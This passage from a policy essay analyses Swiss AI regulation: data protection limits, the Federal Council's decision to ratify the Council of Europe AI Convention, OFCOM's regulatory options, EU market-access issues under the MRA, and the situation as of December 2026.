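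Thouvenin also refers to a comparable EU proposal to amend the General Data Protection Regulation. The proposal is the kind of foreign experience that Weber hoped Switzerland could use if it took its time.

### Questions beyond data protection

Data protection law barely covers some problems of AI and doesn't cover others. Thouvenin writes that one can derive from the current FADP a duty to tell customers that they are dealing with a chatbot, but only with some "legal imagination". He prefers an express rule that would cover every interaction with a machine unless the circumstances make it obvious that a machine is involved. He would put the rule in the FADP even though it would also apply to machines that process no personal data, such as some service robots. He admits that this placement is unsystematic but sees no better statute for the rule.

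Data protection law is also limited when it comes to social media feeds. A recommended video has no legal effect on the user and does not significantly affect her in the sense of Article 21, so she has no right under Article 25 to learn the logic of the recommendation. The Federal Council's draft act on communication platforms and search engines, published in October 2025, would require large platforms to disclose the most important parameters of their recommendation systems and how they weight them. Weber favours sectoral, technology-neutral solutions of this kind. According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a separate draft act to implement the AI Convention will include rules on data protection, and a consultation is scheduled for spring 2027.

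Public authorities face a stricter requirement than companies. In the chapter in Fargnoli, Weber explains that federal bodies need a statutory basis to process personal data with AI. This applies especially to courts, which often lack one at present. In the 2024 special issue, Braun Binder, Laukenmann and Obrecht conclude that the public administration needs at least some new legal bases for using AI. A court that wants software to summarise its case files may therefore have to wait for Parliament to legislate, because interpreting the existing Act may not be enough.

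## 2025 to 2026: the decision to ratify the AI Convention

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the AI Convention, based on OFCOM's *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), the analysis it had commissioned in November 2023. Weber does not appear to have commented publicly on the decision. He published an article in Jusletter IT (2026) a year later, but it is about cooperation between people and AI agents. Any comparison of the decision with his views therefore rests on what he wrote between 2021 and 2024.

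### The options

OFCOM compared 20 countries and found no clear trend. The United Kingdom and Israel preferred sectoral rules, while the EU, Brazil, Canada and South Korea had chosen horizontal ones. It also surveyed 66 federal agencies, and 41 replied. Most of those that replied thought a purely sectoral approach insufficient, partly because separate laws might contradict each other or be introduced at different times. Businesses tended to disagree. Economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, rejected a law on the EU model, and many companies feared bureaucracy.

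OFCOM then outlined three approaches, each going further than the one before.

Switzerland could keep amending laws topic by topic without ratifying the convention. Each agency would deal with the problems it knew, and this was probably the cheapest option because it needed no new coordination. But OFCOM expected gaps and contradictions on questions that arise in every sector, such as how to trace a decision made with AI. It also warned that fundamental rights might be protected too little or too late.

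Ratifying the convention would add coordinated rules on transparency, risk assessment and supervision. OFCOM thought this would show the public that the government took the risks seriously and would keep Swiss protection at the international standard. It described two versions:

- A minimum version would place heavier duties on public bodies than on companies. Only the state and a limited circle of private actors would have to assess the risks of their systems, and supervisors could investigate but perhaps not impose sanctions.
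- A more extensive version would place similar duties on both. It could include a public register that also covers private AI systems, stronger protection against discrimination by companies, and supervisors with the power to impose sanctions. Companies would face more requirements.

Finally, Switzerland could ratify the convention and also pass a product law modelled on the EU AI Act, probably as a separate statute. Swiss companies would then work under the same conditions as their EU competitors, which could make exporting easier. The drawback was dense regulation, even for firms that never export. OFCOM could not estimate how many such firms there are. It cited the EU's impact assessment, which put compliance costs at up to 4 to 5 per cent of investment in high-risk AI, and conformity assessments at a further 2 to 5 per cent.

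### The decision

The Federal Council chose the middle course. According to OFCOM, changes to the law should be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in key areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures, including industry standards and voluntary commitments, will supplement the legislation. OFCOM's summary of the decision mentions neither the minimum nor the more extensive version, though the wish to legislate only where necessary suggests the minimum.

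"Sector-specific" may be a misleading description of the legislation that follows. OFCOM had concluded that ratification would require some cross-sectoral measures in either version. The draft act will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment, which concern banks as much as hospitals. Parliament could still spread these rules over many statutes. The overview left open whether they belong in existing laws or a new one.

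Copyright is a clearer case of legislating field by field. In 2025 OFCOM still called it controversial whether training a model on protected works is relevant under copyright law at all. In October 2026 Lena Leuenberger of the Federal Institute of Intellectual Property presented the plans for a revision at a conference in Bern. *KI und Urheberrecht* (Steiger, 2026) summarises them as payment, a licensing requirement and a reversed burden of proof. Like the job applicant whom software ranked too low, rights holders can rarely see what happened inside the system.

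### What the AI Convention requires

The convention obliges states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout the life cycle of AI systems. It sets out principles such as transparency, accountability, non-discrimination and reliability, and lets each state choose the laws or other measures to implement them. These measures should be stricter the more severe or probable the harm. The convention requires states to examine whether they need bans or moratoria, but does not itself ban any type of AI.

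The Federal Office of Justice compared the treaty with Swiss law, and OFCOM summarised its findings:

| Requirement | State of Swiss law |
|---|---|
| Protection of democratic processes (Art. 5); public consultation on important AI questions (Art. 19) | Appears sufficient |
| Transparency and oversight (Art. 8); safe innovation (Art. 13); remedies (Art. 14); procedural safeguards (Art. 15) | Rules exist but do not go far enough |
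| Risk and impact management (Art. 16); effective oversight of compliance (Art. 26) | Only isolated rules, such as the impact assessment in the revised FADP |

Article 16 of the AI Convention would probably bring the most change. Factsheets from the Swiss Federal Administration describe a specific impact assessment for AI systems as one of its central obligations. Those responsible would have to document the risks, the actual and potential effects, and their approach to managing them. They might also have to test a system before its first use and again after substantial changes. The Council of Europe's AI committee has written HUDERIA, a detailed method for such assessments, but states may adapt or ignore it.

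This duty to assess AI systems is hard to reconcile with technology neutrality, which both Weber and OFCOM favour, because it applies only to AI. The law therefore has to define AI. The convention's definition covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

### How much room companies have

The convention applies directly to public authorities. A state must also address the AI risks posed by private companies in a way that fits the convention's purpose, and declare which measures it intends to take. The Federal Office of Justice concluded that the convention would apply to dealings between private parties only where fundamental rights affect those dealings. Sometimes that effect is direct, as with the constitutional right to equal pay for women and men. More often it depends on a private law statute, such as the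 Civil Code's protection of personality.

How Switzerland uses this freedom matters a great deal for the applicant whom the retailer's software marked down because of her postcode. Even in the minimum version, OFCOM suggested that the duty to inform people should also cover partly automated decisions. She would then learn that software had been used, even though a recruiter made the final choice. To win her case, she would probably need stronger protection against discrimination by companies, which OFCOM discussed mainly under the more extensive version. Non-discrimination is among the subjects of the planned draft, but the government has not said whether the new rules will bind private employers.

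Critics say negotiators weakened the treaty by leaving states this choice. AlgorithmWatch and other civil society groups objected to it before the negotiations ended in 2024. Marti (2024) stresses in *Die KI-Konvention des Europarats* the need to hold technology companies accountable at the start of the AI value chain, where they develop the systems that others use. The treaty also excludes national defence and, with exceptions, research and development. States need not apply it to national security.

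The usual reply is that a treaty for many legal systems has to be flexible. Fifty-seven countries took part in the negotiations, which Switzerland chaired. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that signed on the first day. A state may also do more than the treaty requires. The Council of the European Union (2025) names the AI Act, which is far stricter on companies, as the EU's main instrument for implementing the convention.

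The critics are right that the treaty guarantees little protection against companies if a state chooses weak measures. But a state must still take some measures. OFCOM concluded that private-sector self-regulation would not satisfy the treaty without government action, and that Switzerland would have to create forms of risk assessment and supervision it now lacks. The Swiss declaration on private companies will show how far the criticism applies to Switzerland.

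### The decision and Weber's position

Weber (2024) wrote that the opinions in the special issue he introduced were "not set in stone", so he may have changed his mind since. As far as his published views go, they compare with the government's course as follows:

| | Weber, 2021 to 2024 | Federal Council, 2025 to 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of law | Targeted changes to existing laws, held together by a framework law | Changes as sector-specific as possible; one draft act to implement the treaty | Largely agree |
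| General rules | Possibly new acts on discrimination and IT security; additions to data protection and other statutes | Only in key areas relevant to fundamental rights | Partly agree; IT security is not among the draft's announced subjects |
| Soft law | A main source of detail, with state backing for basic rules | Guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments alongside legislation | Agree on its use; state backing remains open |
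| EU alignment | Equivalent rules, no copy of the AI Act | No product law on the EU model | Agree on not copying |
| AI Convention | Welcomed it because it leaves states freedom | Ratification | Agree |

Weber and the government also differ in method, which the table does not show. Weber would start from the needs of each field, whereas the government starts from the treaty and asks what Switzerland must change to comply. Its draft can therefore leave out even serious problems if the treaty does not address them in detail.

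Weber left open whether AI needs strict liability. OFCOM thought that the general clauses of Swiss civil law could accommodate technical developments, and saw a need to modernise only the Product Liability Act, after the EU had finished revising its own directive.

The similarities are easily explained without Weber's influence, since he and OFCOM both drew on an established Swiss way of legislating. OFCOM cites the Federal Council's 2018 report on distributed ledger technology among the sources for its regulatory principles, and that report preceded the DLT Act, which Weber took as his model.

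### Equivalence and access to the EU market

Weber argued that Swiss rules could be equivalent to EU law without being identical, citing data protection as an example. For products, the relevant treaty is the agreement between Switzerland and the EU on mutual recognition of conformity assessments (MRA), which covers about two thirds of their trade in industrial products by value.

Suppose a company in Winterthur builds a machine that an outside body must inspect before sale. A Swiss body tests it under Swiss technical rules, and the EU accepts the result because the two sides recognise each other's rules as equivalent. The company doesn't need a second test or a representative in the EU.

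If AI controls a safety function of the machine, this arrangement will no longer be enough once the AI Act's duties for such products apply. The MRA does not cover the Act, so a body in the EU will have to do an additional assessment. The company will also need an authorised representative there for the AI component, and the packaging will have to show the importer's address. OFCOM counted 12 of the agreement's 20 product sectors as affected, including toys, lifts, medical devices and motor vehicles.

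The MRA partly supports Weber, since it shows that equivalence can work in product law too. In practice, though, the EU recognises product rules that closely resemble its own. OFCOM wrote that Swiss law would need obligations equivalent to the AI Act's in key aspects before the EU would extend the agreement, and that Swiss risk levels would have to match the EU's. The harm-based rules that Weber had suggested would be unlikely to qualify.

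Adopting rules that closely match the EU's does not guarantee Switzerland access to the EU market. Switzerland had adopted corresponding legislation by the time new EU rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, but the EU refused to update the two sides' mutual recognition agreement (MRA) because negotiations on their wider institutional relationship had made no progress. Swiss manufacturers lost mutual recognition and have since needed an EU assessment and an EU representative.

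In data protection, by contrast, the European Commission decides on its own whether to recognise a foreign country's law, and it has recognised Switzerland's. Switzerland and the EU do not have to renegotiate a treaty each time the EU changes a technical rule. Under the MRA, both sides must agree to an update, and either can hold it back for unrelated reasons.

The same facts also weaken the case for copying the EU's AI Act. OFCOM found that a Swiss version would not ease market access unless Switzerland and the EU also adapted the MRA. That can happen only after a new package of Swiss-EU agreements takes effect, in 2028 at the earliest. The Federal Council consulted on the package until the end of October 2025 and planned to send it to Parliament in March 2026. Until the MRA changes, a Swiss copy of the Act would burden firms that sell only in Switzerland and do little for exporters. Weber's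 advice not to copy the Act is therefore sound for now, even though his comparison with data protection is weak.

The MRA matters less for software outside these product sectors, such as hiring tools, because providers can usually check their own systems.

### Pace and the EU's postponement

In 2024 Weber defended Switzerland's slow pace, arguing that the country could learn from foreign experience. The EU has since postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). The duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027. A country that had copied the Act with its original dates would have had to amend its law or regulate its own companies ahead of the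 EU.

The delay also gives Swiss exporters another year before they face double assessments, and shortens the time they would face them before the two sides could extend the MRA. But the EU has only postponed these duties, and other parts of the Act already apply. As finews.ch's *KI im Einsatz, Haftung ungeklärt* (2026) points out, strict duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and also affect companies based in Switzerland.

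One reason for the postponement counts against Weber's wider theory that soft law can keep up with technology better than statutes. The EU legislator finished the Act in 2024, but the standards organisations were late with the technical norms that providers of high-risk systems need. The Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed the delay. Private rule-making can also be slow, especially when many companies and experts have to agree on the details.

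The EU's experience does not justify every Swiss delay. Rejected job applicants are no better protected in the meantime, and Switzerland can decide whether private employers may discriminate without waiting for European product standards. In Heimann's interview *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch attributes the slow pace to intensive lobbying. Her explanation concerns the causes of the delay and Weber's argument concerns its possible benefits, so both can be right.

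### Where things stand in December 2026

Switzerland has signed the AI Convention but not ratified it. Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, who heads DETEC, signed it in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*. Some guides wrongly describe this as ratification. A Swiss Federal Administration release mentions only the signing, and OFCOM still says that the Federal Council has decided to ratify the convention, not that it has done so.

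The Federal Council had asked for a consultation draft by the end of 2026. In March 2026 the University of St. Gallen (2026) held a conference on AI regulation in anticipation of that deadline. On 28 October, however, OFCOM announced that the consultation would take place in spring 2027. Five subjects have been announced, but the duties under them are unknown because the government has published no draft text.

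The non-binding work has produced its first results. OFCOM has published a survey of current and planned AI measures in sectors such as transport, energy and health, and a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own code of conduct, with model clauses at three levels of detail. The guide is soft law. It provides a state template but does not make the resulting codes binding, so it falls short of the co-regulation Weber proposed for basic rules.

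Pressure for stricter rules is also growing in Parliament. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reports that National Council members from all parliamentary groups want the 2027 AI summit in Geneva to focus on global risks. They will also have a say on the convention. Ratification before 2028 looks unlikely, since the consultation, the parliamentary debate and a possible referendum are still ahead.
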